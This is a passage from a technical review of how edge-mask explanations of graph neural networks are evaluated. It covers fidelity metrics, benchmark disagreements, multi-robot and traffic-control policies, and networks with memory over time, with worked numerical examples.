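Real datasets do not record which edges a network used, so researchers test explanations indirectly. One kind of test runs the network again with only the explanation's edges or with those edges removed. Another uses artificial graphs in which researchers know which pattern determines the label. The two kinds of test can disagree badly. In one benchmark, the method that best recovered the known pattern chose edges that did worse than random ones when the network had to predict from the explanation alone.

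### Fidelity, sparsity and unfaithfulness

Let $G$ be the full graph, $S$ the edges in the explanation, and $p$ the probability that the network gives to the class it originally predicted. The two fidelity scores are

$$\mathrm{Fid}_+ = p(G) - p(G \setminus S), \qquad \mathrm{Fid}_- = p(G) - p(S)$$

Positive fidelity is the drop in probability when we remove the explanation, so higher is better. Negative fidelity is the drop when we keep only the explanation, so lower is better. The combined score is their difference, $\mathrm{Fid}_\Delta = \mathrm{Fid}_+ - \mathrm{Fid}_-$. Sparsity is the share of edges that the explanation leaves out.

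The terminology is not settled, so it is safer to check a metric's formula than to rely on its name. Kailas, Jain and Ravichandar (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination*, use positive fidelity to measure necessity, while *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026) gives "sufficiency" as another name for positive fidelity.

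Unfaithfulness compares the network's whole output distribution $f$ instead of one probability. Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, define it as

$$1 - \exp\big(-\mathrm{KL}\big(f(G)\,\|\,f(S)\big)\big)$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The score is 0 if the explanation reproduces the output exactly, and it approaches 1 as the two outputs diverge.

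Suppose a node adds up the messages 2, −2 and 1 to get 1, and the probability of "yes" is the sigmoid of that sum. The probability is then 0.73.

| Explanation | Sparsity | $\mathrm{Fid}_+$ | $\mathrm{Fid}_-$ | $\mathrm{Fid}_\Delta$ | Unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 0.46 | −0.15 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 67% | 0.23 | 0 | 0.23 | 0 |
| 2 and 1 | 33% | 0.61 | −0.22 | 0.83 | 0.24 |
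| All three | 0% | 0.23 | 0 | 0.23 | 0 |

The pair 2 and 1 has the best difference and the worst unfaithfulness. Removing the −2 makes the network more confident than it was originally, which improves the pair's fidelity score. Kailas and colleagues take absolute values, so the −0.22 becomes 0.22 and the pair's difference falls from 0.83 to 0.39. The table also shows why nobody should report fidelity without sparsity, since the whole graph scores exactly the same as the message 1 alone.

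Some researchers merge the two fidelities into a characterization score, which *The GECo algorithm for Graph Neural Networks Explanation* (2024) credits to Amara and colleagues, who built the GraphFramEx benchmark. *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes it as a weighted harmonic mean of positive and negative fidelity. Because lower negative fidelity is better, the second term has to be $1 - \mathrm{Fid}_-$ for this to make sense. With equal weights, the score is

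$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{Fid}_+\,(1-\mathrm{Fid}_-)}{\mathrm{Fid}_+ + (1-\mathrm{Fid}_-)}$$

A harmonic mean is low if either term is low. An explanation with both fidelities at 0.9 is necessary but far from sufficient, so the two terms are 0.9 and 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. Their harmonic mean is 0.18, while their ordinary average is 0.5.

### Soft masks and masks of different sizes

One way to score a soft mask is to multiply each message by its weight $w$ for negative fidelity and by $1-w$ for positive fidelity. Suppose a method gives the messages 2, −2 and 1 the weights 0.9, 0.1 and 0.6. The complement then sums to −1.2, and positive fidelity is 0.50. If we first harden the mask with a threshold of 0.5, it keeps the 2 and the 1, and positive fidelity is 0.61. If we keep only the top edge, it is 0.46. The same mask therefore has three different scores, and the choice of which to report can affect the ranking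 of methods. A soft mask that gives every edge a weight of 0.5 is its own complement, so its $\mathrm{Fid}_\Delta$ is 0 on any graph.

Hard masks have no intermediate weights, but their scores depend heavily on how many edges they keep. Suppose a node receives ten messages of 0.4 each, and the probability of "yes" is the sigmoid of their sum minus 2. Because the messages are identical, all explanations of the same size are equally good. But an explanation with two edges has a $\mathrm{Fid}_\Delta$ of −0.54, and one with eight edges has +0.54. A method can therefore appear better just by returning larger explanations.

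The usual remedy is to compare methods at the same sparsity, as *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* does. *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* (2026) instead reports $\mathrm{Fid}_\Delta$ averaged over several sparsity levels. Either is reasonable for methods that rank edges. GraphMask is harder to compare this way, because taking the top 25% of its edges may split a large group of edges with nearly equal scores. It would be fairer to take the edges GraphMask keeps and compare them with the same number of top-ranked edges from each of the other methods.

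### Graphs unlike the training data

A more serious problem, even at equal sparsity, is that fidelity assumes the network's output on a partial graph is meaningful, although the network may never have processed such a graph in training.

*Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from MUTAG, the mutagenicity dataset. The nitro group that explains many of its labels has only two edges, while a molecule in the version of MUTAG that Agarwal and colleagues use has about 61 on average. If a network's probability falls when it receives two edges instead of 61, the other edges may have mattered, or the network may be unreliable on tiny fragments, and the score is the same in both cases.

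*GInX-Eval* (2023) shows that this shift happens in practice. On MUTAG, explanations of a toxic molecule were closer to the network's internal representations of non-toxic molecules. The paper's method comparisons also varied between datasets, but because of the shift, we can't tell whether the datasets themselves were the cause.

Scores also depend on whether a test deletes an edge or only sets its message to zero, which Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni call suppression in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*. Deletion also makes the network recalculate neighbour counts and attention weights. Suppose a node averages the messages 2, −2 and 1, which gives 1/3, and the explanation keeps only the edge carrying the 1. If we delete the other two edges, the average becomes 1. If we suppress their messages instead, it stays at 1/3, so the explanation reproduces the original output only under suppression.

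Di Mauro and colleagues prove that the two operations give the same result if nodes add up their messages and each message's coefficient does not depend on which other edges exist. This holds for GIN, a common type of graph network, but not for GCN, which scales messages by the number of neighbours, or GATv2, which uses attention. They then built two versions of integrated gradients, one for each operation, used each operation to remove up to half the edges in order of importance, and measured the damage. In nine of the 11 combinations of a dataset with GCN or GATv2, each version did better when the test used its own operation. With GIN, the two tests gave the same results to within rounding error.

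They also found that removing the two directions of an undirected edge together, instead of separately, changed the result on one synthetic dataset.

Di Mauro and colleagues did not test GraphMask, but the same kind of mismatch affects it. GraphMask trains its gates with baseline vectors, while the benchmark by Nerini and colleagues, where it did badly, deletes edges.

### Removing only a few edges at random

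Zheng and colleagues propose to make the altered graphs less strange by changing fewer edges. Let $E_\alpha(S)$ be a random sample that includes each edge of $S$ with probability $\alpha$. Their robust versions of fidelity are

$$\mathrm{Fid}_{\alpha_1,+} = \mathbb{E}\big[p(G) - p\big(G \setminus E_{\alpha_1}(S)\big)\big]$$

$$\mathrm{Fid}_{\alpha_2,-} = \mathbb{E}\big[p(G) - p\big(S \cup E_{\alpha_2}(G \setminus S)\big)\big]$$

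Setting $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0$ gives the original scores, while setting $\alpha_1 = 0$ and $\alpha_2 = 1$ leaves the graph unchanged, so both scores are always 0. Zheng and colleagues use $\alpha_1 = 0.1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0.9$, so each sample removes about a tenth of the explanation for positive fidelity and about a tenth of everything else for negative fidelity. They average over 50 samples.

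The scores were tested on graphs with a known motif, where the correct explanation was damaged by different amounts by dropping some of its edges and adding wrong ones. A good score should get steadily worse as the damage increases. For positive fidelity, this means a rank correlation of −1 with the amount of damage.

| Dataset | GCN, original | GCN, robust | GIN, original | GIN, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
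| Tree-Cycles | 0.23 | −0.99 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.10 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| BA-2Motifs | −0.92 | −1.00 | −0.84 | −1.00 |
| MUTAG | −0.19 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

The original score was close to useless in several of these cases, and on Tree-Grid with GIN it was exactly backwards. The robust score fixed all of them except Tree-Grid with GIN. The near-perfect correlations are a little less impressive than they look, because each is computed over only six levels of damage, averaged over many samples, but the difference from the original score is so large that this hardly matters.

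The repair assumes that a network becomes less reliable as we change more edges. In the proof by Zheng and colleagues, the network's chance of matching the best possible classifier falls as a graph gets farther from typical graphs. The proof also assumes that each class has its own motif.

Removing a few edges at a time brings back the blind spot of single-edge removal, a drawback that Zheng and colleagues don't discuss. In the earlier example, a node outputs 1 if it receives a message on edge $c$ and on at least one of $a$ and $b$. If the explanation is $a$ and $b$, removing both changes the output to 0, so the original positive fidelity is 1. The robust version removes both in only 1% of samples and gives 0.01. For the explanation $c$, it gives 0.1. The scores of two equally necessary explanations therefore differ by a factor of ten. The robust scores also don't address explanation size,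 as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge.

### Retraining, replacement graphs and baseline vectors

Another approach is to train the network on the altered graphs. *GInX-Eval* removes the edges that a method ranks highest, retrains the network on the reduced graphs, and measures how much performance falls. Because the retrained network has learned from such graphs, a drop is no longer just a result of unfamiliar input.

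This assumes that the retrained network relies on the same information as the original, which is often false. If edges $a$ and $b$ carry the same information and the original network used only $a$, the retrained network can learn to use $b$ without losing accuracy. Edge $a$ would then appear unimportant. The pattern of removed edges can also reveal the label. If a method removes a ring from every toxic molecule, the network can learn to recognise the gap. Retraining therefore measures how much the edges contribute to the dataset's information about the labels, rather than how one trained network uses them. Zheng and colleagues also object that the person evaluating an explanation often can't retrain the network.

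A third repair keeps the network unchanged and adds ordinary surroundings to the explanation. *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks* lists several methods of this kind. MixupExplainer augments the graphs to reduce the shift, ProxyExplainer constructs a proxy graph that resembles the training data, and D4Explainer uses a generative model. They all depend on the new surroundings being typical and carrying no evidence about the class. If we put a nitro group into a new molecule that contains an amino group, which also indicates mutagenicity, the network may predict "mutagenic" because of the amino group, and we will attribute the prediction to the nitro group.

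GraphMask replaces dropped messages with a baseline vector instead of deleting them, so it avoids reducing the graph to tiny fragments. This assumes that one vector per layer can stand in for any dropped message without adding evidence of its own. Training doesn't enforce this directly, because it rewards a baseline for preserving the output, whether or not the baseline resembles a normal message.

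The baseline also suits negative fidelity better than positive fidelity. During training, it mostly replaces messages that the gates classify as superfluous, and measuring negative fidelity repeats those conditions. Measuring positive fidelity means replacing the messages that GraphMask kept, and nothing in training ensures that the result is a sensible input for later layers. A large drop in probability may again be due to the unusual input rather than the importance of the replaced messages.

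All of these repairs still require assumptions, so it seems best to treat fidelity as a way to compare methods under the same procedure. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* explicitly takes this position. Random masks of the same size are still a useful control, although the graphs they produce may be more or less unusual than those produced by the explanation masks.

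### Planted motifs

Artificial graphs seem to avoid these difficulties. The BA-Shapes dataset is a random graph with five-node "houses" attached, and a network has to tell which nodes belong to a house. The edges of the house are then the correct explanation. GraphMask's star test uses the same principle with colours.

Agarwal and colleagues score an edge mask against such an answer key with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges in both the mask and the key divided by the number in either. If a house has six edges and a method returns four of them plus two others, the index is 4/8, or 0.5. When a graph has several valid explanations, they use the one the mask matches best.

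The main objections to scoring explanations against a planted pattern come from Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer's 2021 paper *When Comparing to Ground Truth Is Wrong*. As Agarwal and colleagues restate them, more than one pattern may determine the label, and the network may have learned one the researchers didn't choose. A network with poor accuracy may not have learned the planted pattern at all. In some datasets, the answer is so easy to find that random edges score well. In the first two cases, a perfectly faithful explanation gets a low score because it shows that the network did something else.

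This could also explain the odd Tree-Grid result. Zheng and colleagues suspect that GIN generalises poorly on that task. If GIN never learned the grid motif, a fidelity score that conflicts with the motif might accurately reflect the network's behaviour.

Agarwal and colleagues built a generator, ShapeGGen, to answer these objections. It joins many small subgraphs, each containing a motif such as a house, and a node's class depends on how many motifs touch its immediate neighbourhood. This gives every node a unique, known correct explanation. The standard dataset has 13,150 nodes and 46,472 edges, with 11 features per node.

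The design deals with redundant motifs better than with Faber's central point. Four of the 11 features correlate with the class, so a network could classify many nodes correctly from their own features and make little use of the houses. Even if the data has only one correct explanation for each label, the network may not rely on it. High accuracy makes it more likely that the network uses the motif, but only an intervention on the motif's edges can confirm it, and that again means testing the network on graphs unlike those it was trained on.

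### What the large benchmarks found

Agarwal and colleagues' benchmark, GraphXAI, compares eight explanation methods with random explanations. Three of the eight produce edge masks. The table gives their results on the standard ShapeGGen dataset. Lower instability is better, and the next part explains this measure.

| Method | Match with the motif | Unfaithfulness | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|
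| Random edges | 0.135 | 0.419 | 1.167 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.152 | 0.302 | 0.995 |
| PGExplainer | 0.117 | 0.171 | 1.000 |
| SubgraphX | 0.271 | 0.548 | 0.815 |

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that SubgraphX gives the most reliable edge explanations on average across their five metrics, two of which concern fairness. However, SubgraphX had the worst unfaithfulness score even though it matched the motif best. PGExplainer had the best unfaithfulness score but matched the motif less well than random edges did.

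The same conflict appears on a dataset of 12,000 molecules, where the task is to detect a benzene ring. SubgraphX matched the ring best, scoring 0.371, but its unfaithfulness, 0.513, was the same as that of random explanations. Integrated gradients had the lowest unfaithfulness, 0.182, but matched the ring worst, scoring 0.044 compared with 0.108 for random explanations.

One of the two measures must be misleading, and the benchmark can't show which. The networks may rely on something other than the ring, in which case integrated gradients is right, or the small graphs left after masking may distort the unfaithfulness score. Scoring the benzene ring itself as an explanation would be a simple control. If the ring had high unfaithfulness in an accurate network, that would cast doubt on the score or show that the network does not use the ring alone.

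The ranking also depends on whether the mask covers nodes or edges. When the methods selected nodes on the ShapeGGen graph, SubgraphX was best on both measures, with a match of 0.324 and an unfaithfulness of 0.254.

GraphXAI did not test GraphMask. Agarwal and colleagues mention it only as an example of a self-explaining network whose masks their metrics could evaluate in future, although GraphMask is a post-hoc method.

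Two other well-known benchmarks serve different purposes. According to Nerini and colleagues, GraphFramEx applies the characterization score to real-world graphs, and GNNX-BENCH tests the stability of perturbation methods and how much they depend on the type of graph network.

The 2026 benchmark by Nerini and colleagues includes GraphMask. It covers five datasets, among them the Cora citation graph, a GitHub graph and BA-Shapes, with 100 predictions for each combination of task and dataset. The next table gives the range of average scores across the four kinds of task. The first column extends the earlier comparison with random removal orders to all eight methods. The second column shows how similar repeated explanations of the same prediction are, where 1 means identical.

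| Method | Better than random order | Similarity of repeated runs |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.84–1.00 | 1.00 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.83–1.00 | 1.00 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81–1.00 | 1.00 |
| Deconvolution | 0.81–1.00 | 1.00 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.58–0.75 | 1.00 |
| Saliency (plain gradients) | 0.57–0.68 | 1.00 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.48–0.60 | 0.96–0.99 |
| GraphMask | 0.31–0.48 | 0.80–0.89 |

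GNNExplainer's edge rankings were barely distinguishable from random, although its node-feature rankings were much better, at 0.90 for node classification. Company restrictions prevent Nerini and colleagues from releasing their library, so outsiders can't easily check which version of GraphMask it ran.

Scores also depend on the network being explained. *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (2026) applies one gradient method to eight graph models on eight datasets. Three models, GFT, GraphSAGE and GIT, had average fidelity scores of 31.3, 27.2 and 24.3, while the other five averaged 14 or less. Only a few models consistently gave edge scores that beat random removal. A method that explains one network well may therefore explain another poorly.

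### Stability

Researchers use "stability" to mean several things. Agarwal and colleagues slightly alter a node's features and edges, keep only the altered copies on which the network behaves almost the same, and record the largest cosine distance between the original mask and a new one. A distance of 0 means the masks are proportional, and 1 means they have nothing in common. By this measure, none of the three edge-mask methods was stable. PGExplainer scored 1.000 with no measurable variation. That is strange for a method that computes its masks with one fixed network, and its node masks scored much better, at 0.217. Empty edge masks could produce this result, but the published tables don't show whether the masks were empty.

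Nerini and colleagues keep the input the same and run the method again. They rescale both masks, $s_1$ and $s_2$, to length 1 and compute

$$1 - \tfrac12\,\lVert \hat s_1 - \hat s_2 \rVert$$

This measure can make a method look more stable than it is. Suppose GNNExplainer gives three edges the weights 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, and a second run gives 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51. The similarity is 0.98, but the ranking is reversed. This may be why GNNExplainer scores at least 0.96 in this benchmark, even though Di Mauro and colleagues found that restarts on the same graph often gave weakly correlated rankings. In their pilot tests, the rankings had not reliably settled even after 1,600 training steps, and their main experiment used only 100.

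GraphMask's scores of 0.80 to 0.89 are also hard to interpret, because the similarity expected by chance depends on how many edges the masks keep. Two hard masks that each keep a random 90% of the edges have a similarity of about 0.78, while two that each keep a random 10% have a similarity of about 0.33. The same score can therefore mean strong agreement or almost none. Schlichtkrull and colleagues compared GraphMask's training seeds using Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for this kind of chance overlap.

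*Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* uses the word in another sense, to mean how little fidelity changes between sparsity levels. A method could score well on this measure and still select different edges on every run.

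## What happens when a policy is explained one timestep at a time?

A policy is a function that chooses an agent's action from the information the agent has. A robot crossing a room applies its policy at every timestep, and each action changes what the robot observes next. If the policy has no memory, we can treat each timestep as a separate prediction and compute an edge mask for it with any of the methods described so far. Kailas and colleagues did this for teams of simulated robots that coordinate by exchanging messages, and GraphMask produced the worst explanations of the three methods they compared.

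### Robots that cannot sense each other

In these teams, each robot is a node and sends a message to every robot, including itself. Teams of three, four and five robots therefore exchange 9, 16 and 25 messages per timestep. A single attention layer combines the messages each robot receives, and a small network turns the result into an action.

The robots can't sense each other, so they have to coordinate through messages. In the navigation task, each robot drives to its own goal without hitting the others. In the passage task, the team starts in formation on one side of a wall, passes through a narrow gap, and has to regroup on the other side. In the discovery task, the robots search for a landmark that at least two of them must reach at the same time.

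Kailas and colleagues ran 50 episodes for each condition and explained the policy at every timestep with GraphMask, GNNExplainer and the layer's attention weights. They scored each explanation for fidelity and unfaithfulness, then averaged the scores over timesteps and episodes. GraphMask tended to have the lowest fidelity difference and the highest unfaithfulness. GNNExplainer had the highest fidelity difference. Attention weights were slightly less unfaithful than GNNExplainer in five of the nine combinations of task and team size, and slightly more unfaithful in the other four.

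GraphMask also had the worst average unfaithfulness when navigation policies controlled up to three more robots than in training. The paper doesn't mention retraining the policies with different random seeds, so each result may come from a single policy. But the ranking was similar across the nine combinations, so GraphMask's poor scores are unlikely to be due to chance.

### Are hard masks to blame?

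Kailas and colleagues suggest that GraphMask did badly because its hard masks can't show degrees of influence. If a robot gives its four incoming messages attention weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, a hard mask can only keep or drop each message.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the mask that keeps every message is also hard and has an unfaithfulness of 0. GraphMask's masks were unfaithful because they dropped messages that affected the actions. The study doesn't report how many messages the masks kept, so we can't tell whether GraphMask dropped too many messages or the wrong ones.

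One possible reason is that these small, fully connected teams have few unnecessary edges. GraphMask could drop 73% to 96% of the messages in the language networks, but a robot in a team of three receives only two messages from teammates, and the tasks are designed to require communication.

The software could also be responsible. Kailas and colleagues used PyTorch Geometric for training and evaluation, but they don't say which implementation of GraphMask they ran or link to their code. If they used the library's class, its threshold closed at least one gate at every timestep, even when the robots needed every message. Its gates may also have stayed untrained in the navigation policies, whose attention layer turns a few raw observations into 32 numbers per robot.

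These explanations are easy to test because the teams are small. With one layer of message passing, each robot's action depends only on the messages it receives, so a robot in a team of five has $2^5 = 32$ possible hard masks. One run can test a different mask for each robot, so 32 runs per timestep would cover every mask for every robot, which is fewer runs than GNNExplainer uses for one explanation. If the best hard masks scored well at moderate sizes, the problem would be GraphMask's choice of edges or its implementation, not the use of hard masks.

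The study's data would also suit the amortised version of GraphMask. Navigation episodes with three robots averaged about 48 timesteps, so 50 episodes would provide about 2,400 graphs for training one gate network.

### Penalising diffuse attention

Kailas and colleagues also tried to make the policies easier to explain. They added a penalty to PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, that discourages robots from spreading their attention widely. For a robot with attention weights $a_1,\dots,a_N$, the new loss is

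$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{PPO}} + \lambda H(a), \qquad H(a) = -\sum_j a_j \log a_j$$

The entropy $H$ is highest when all the weights are equal and 0 when one weight is 1. The experiments use $\lambda = 10$ for navigation and $\lambda = 50$ for the other tasks.

With the penalty, attention weights became the best explanation on both measures, while the results for GNNExplainer were mixed. GraphMask's unfaithfulness fell consistently, but its fidelity difference hardly changed, because negative fidelity improved and positive fidelity got worse. The lower unfaithfulness fits the hard-mask explanation, but it would also fit if GraphMask had been dropping too many messages, because dropping a message has less effect when attention is concentrated on a few others.

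Kailas and colleagues conclude that the penalty reduces task performance little or not at all. That is mostly true, but some policies changed noticeably. In the passage task with four robots, the share of robots that reached their goals rose from 69% to 100%, while the share of episodes without collisions between robots fell from 58% to 32%. In the discovery task with four robots, the average time to find the landmark rose from 95 to 135 timesteps, although it varied a lot between episodes. The explanations therefore describe a policy that may behave differently from the original, which is also a drawback of GSAT's fine-tuning.

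A robot can also lower its entropy by attending only to itself, because its own message is one of those it receives. Only the task reward discourages this.

### Does lower entropy separate a mask from its complement?

Kailas and colleagues support the penalty with a mathematical argument. They treat the attention weights as a soft mask, so an edge with weight $a$ has weight $1-a$ in the complement. They measure the distance between the mask and its complement by summing $|2a-1|$ over all edges. Kailas and colleagues note that equal weights give the smallest possible distance and the highest entropy, and conclude that lowering the entropy moves the mask away from its complement.

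The conclusion doesn't follow, because equal weights are not the only ones with the smallest distance. One robot's weights sum to 1, so at most one of them can exceed one half. If none does, each term is $1-2a_j$ and the sum is always $N-2$. In general,

$$\sum_{j=1}^N |2a_j-1| = N-2+4\max\big(0,\; a_{\max}-\tfrac12\big)$$

where $a_{\max}$ is the largest weight. The distance therefore depends only on how far the largest weight exceeds one half. The table gives four examples for a robot in a team of four.

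| Attention weights | Entropy | Distance from complement | Fidelity difference in a simple case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 1.39 | 2 | −0.50 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.94 | 2.8 | 0.04 |
| 1/2, 1/2, 0, 0 | 0.69 | 2 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 |

Going from equal weights to two weights of one half halves the entropy but leaves the distance unchanged. Going from the second row to the third lowers both, contrary to the argument. Kailas and colleagues note that the distance has no gradient close to equal weights, which is why they penalise entropy instead. But the distance stays flat until one weight reaches a half.

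The last column suggests a simpler reason why the penalty helped. The calculation assumes that every message has the value 1 before attention, the output is the weighted sum, and the mask is applied after attention, so each message is multiplied by its attention weight twice. With four equal weights, the explanation shrinks the output from 1 to 0.25, while the complement leaves 0.75, so the explanation looks worse than the complement. When one weight is 1, the explanation reproduces the output exactly.

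In this simple case, the fidelity difference depends on both the scale of the weights and which messages they favour. The weights in the third row are nonzero only for the two messages the robot uses, but their fidelity difference is 0. Dividing all four weights by the largest one would turn the mask into 1, 1, 0, 0 and raise the fidelity difference to 1 without changing the policy. Kailas and colleagues don't specify how their masks enter the attention layer, so it is unclear how much this affected their results. Rescaling the attention weights before scoring them could show how much.

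### What an average over timesteps leaves out

Averaging the error over timesteps gives each one equal weight, though some matter far more. Suppose an episode has 50 timesteps, and two robots meet at the narrow gap during five of them. One explanation has an error of 0 in open space and 1 at the gap, while another has an error of 0.1 throughout. Both average 0.1, but the first has all its error at the timesteps when the robots might collide.

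The average also can't show whether masks change sensibly from one timestep to the next. Suppose two teammates send a robot the same information. A method could keep one teammate's message at odd timesteps and the other's at even timesteps, and every mask would score well because either message is sufficient. Someone watching the masks would think the robot keeps switching its attention, although the policy uses both messages the same way throughout. One can check for this by explaining the same timestep several times. If masks from consecutive timesteps differ no more than repeated masks from one timestep, we can't learn anything about the policy from the differences.

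Influence can also travel through the environment. Suppose robot B sends robot A a message at timestep 10 and A swerves. At timestep 12, A reports its new position to robot C, which brakes. The mask for timestep 12 can highlight the message from A to C, but it has no edge for B's earlier message. Even though the policy has no memory, B's message affects C because it changed A's position.

Small errors can add up in the same way. If dropping a message shifts a robot by 1 cm per timestep, always in the same direction, the robot is half a metre off course after 50 timesteps. If the shifts alternate between left and right, their average size is still 1 cm, but the robot ends up on course.

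Finding such effects requires running the simulator for a whole episode with the mask applied to the messages and comparing the robots' paths with the originals. Kailas and colleagues report task performance only for policies with no messages masked.

### Explaining which block a robot moves

Single-step explanations are more useful when each step is a large decision. In *Efficient and Interpretable Robot Manipulation with Graph Neural Networks*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2021) used 20 expert demonstrations to train a policy to stack blocks. Its graph has a node for every block and every target position, with edges between all pairs. At each step the policy chooses a block and a target, and a ready-made routine moves the block there, so stacking three blocks takes only three decisions.

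Lin and colleagues explained each decision with a modified GNNExplainer. The policy compares all the nodes to make one choice, so their version keeps every node in the graph and limits the number of edges and features. The most important edges always started or ended at the chosen block. They take this as evidence that the policy based its choice on how that block related to its neighbours.

That may be right, but hindsight bias would produce the same pattern. The policy scores every block and chooses the one with the highest score, so messages that lowered the other blocks' scores also contributed to the choice. A mask fitted to the known choice can omit those messages if the chosen block's own edges are enough to give it the highest score.

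The feature masks are more convincing because Lin and colleagues compared them across many decisions. In a task with three stacks of three blocks, one type of graph network filled only 60% of the targets, while three others filled 88% to 100%. The weak network relied mainly on the blocks' coordinates. The others also used a feature that records whether a target is still empty, though one of them did so only with more training data. Rules based on coordinates work for a single stack but can fail with several stacks in different places. The masks therefore suggest a specific reason why the weak network failed, although Lin and colleagues already knew it had failed when they looked for a reason.

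The policy doesn't remember its earlier moves, but it can observe their results through the feature for empty targets. An explanation of the third move may show that a filled target mattered without identifying the move that filled it.

### Masks inside the policy

The policy can also learn to choose which messages to use. *Bayesian Ego-graph Inference for Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Duan, Lu and Xuan, 2025) introduces such a method, BayesG, for traffic lights. Each light is an agent that can communicate with lights at neighbouring junctions. At every timestep, it samples a hard mask over these links and chooses its signal using only the links that remain. Training combines the policy's loss with a penalty of the same form as GSAT's, which pulls each link's probability of being kept towards a fixed default.

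In tests on five simulated road networks with 25 to 167 traffic lights, BayesG earned higher rewards than six other methods. On two of the networks, Duan and colleagues also compared learned masks with random masks and no masks. Learned masks did best and random masks did much worse, so the choice of links matters to the policy.

A closed link in BayesG carries no message at that timestep, so there is no need to test whether the policy would have made the same choice without it. But the neighbour may still have influenced the decision, because the mask depends on the neighbours' states. Suppose a traffic light closes its link to the north because the northern junction is empty, then gives more green time to the east. The northern junction affected the decision even though the mask shows its link as closed. The agents also have memory, so a message from an earlier timestep can still affect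 the decision after its link closes.

To interpret the masks, Duan and colleagues compared them with a traffic map at what they call time step 1,400. Episodes on this road network have only 720 control steps of five seconds each, so they probably mean 1,400 simulated seconds, or step 280. The strongest links ran from quiet junctions towards congested ones. Duan and colleagues conclude that lights outside a congested area adjust early to relieve it. This is plausible, but a map of one moment can't establish what the messages did. Closing those links at that moment and continuing the simulation would show whether congestion gets worse without them.

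### Finding the timesteps that matter

Other methods look for important timesteps instead of important edges. *MAGIC-MASK* (Maliha and Hougen, 2025) extends an earlier method, StateMask, which replaces an agent's action with a random one and measures how much the reward changes. In MAGIC-MASK, each agent has a mask network that outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each state. The agent follows its policy if the number is above 0.5 and acts at random otherwise. The agents also share the states they have tested, so that they explore different ones. Because the mask applies to actions, the method can show when an agent's decision mattered but not whose message led to it.

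To evaluate MAGIC-MASK, Maliha and Hougen randomised the actions at the timesteps it marked as critical. In two board and card games, the video game Pong and a driving simulation, this reduced the reward by 15.0% to 16.2%. Randomising the actions at the timesteps chosen by StateMask reduced it by 11.6% to 12.4%. The larger drop should mean that MAGIC-MASK found more important moments, but marking more timesteps would also cause a larger drop, and the comparison doesn't include how many each method marked.

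The paper is also inconsistent about what these results mean. Maliha and Hougen say that a larger drop indicates a better explanation, but they mark smaller drops as better in their table and describe MAGIC-MASK's drops as the smallest when they are the largest. Their algorithm treats states at or below the threshold as critical and shares them, while their appendix defines critical states as those above it.

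The main loss for the mask network raises another doubt. It pulls the average mask value towards the threshold of 0.5:

$$\mathcal L = \big(\mathbb E[m]-0.5\big)^2$$

A network that outputs 0.5 for every state minimises this loss without distinguishing between timesteps. Maliha and Hougen add a term for preserving the reward, so anything the network learns about critical timesteps must come from that term. These problems make the results weak evidence for MAGIC-MASK, but measuring the effect of random actions on reward is still a reasonable way to find important timesteps.

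Such a method could make it practical to test messages by their effect on a whole episode. A team of five robots exchanges 20 messages per timestep, excluding messages robots send to themselves, or 2,000 over 100 timesteps. Replacing each message separately and running the rest of the episode would take 2,000 simulations. If random actions at ten timesteps account for most of the lost reward, testing only the messages from those timesteps would take 200. Each simulation should use the same random numbers as the original episode, so that only the replaced message can change the outcome.

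## Can an edge mask explain a network that remembers earlier timesteps?

An edge mask can explain a memoryless policy one timestep at a time, but many networks that forecast traffic or flag suspicious payments have a memory, a vector they update at each timestep and use at the next. Their output at 9:10 can depend on a message from 9:00, even if no edge carries anything relevant at 9:10. To explain that output, the mask has to cover the earlier messages, and the masked run has to recompute the memory without the messages the mask drops.

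### Snapshots and events

A temporal graph neural network processes a graph that changes over time. *GRExplainer* (Li, Wang and Yan, 2025) distinguishes two kinds by their input. A snapshot-based network receives a sequence of ordinary graphs, one for each time slot, while an event-based network receives a stream of timestamped events, such as new edges. For example, a bank could record its payments as one graph per day or as a list with exact times. The list keeps payments between the same two accounts separate, which matters because they may differ in importance.

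Whether an edge mask can explain the influence of earlier timesteps depends mainly on where the network stores them. T-GCN, a snapshot-based traffic forecaster, combines a graph network with a recurrent network, which carries a hidden state from one timestep to the next. EvolveGCN uses a recurrent network to update the graph network's weights between snapshots. TGAT, an event-based network, applies attention directly to past events and encodes how long ago each one happened. Those events are edges in its current computation, so an ordinary edge mask can include them. TGN adds a memory for each node. If a mask hides an old event from TGN's attention but doesn't change the memory, the event can still affect the output.

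### A message that matters two timesteps later

Suppose a node halves its memory at every timestep and then adds the new message:

$$h(t) = 0.5\,h(t-1) + m(t), \qquad h(0)=0$$

The messages at three timesteps are 4, 0 and 0, so the memory is 4, then 2, then 1. At timestep 3, the network outputs "yes" if the memory exceeds 0.5.

| What we drop | Memory at timestep 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | yes |
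| The message at timestep 3 | 1 | yes |
| The message at timestep 2 | 1 | yes |
| The message at timestep 1 | 0 | no |
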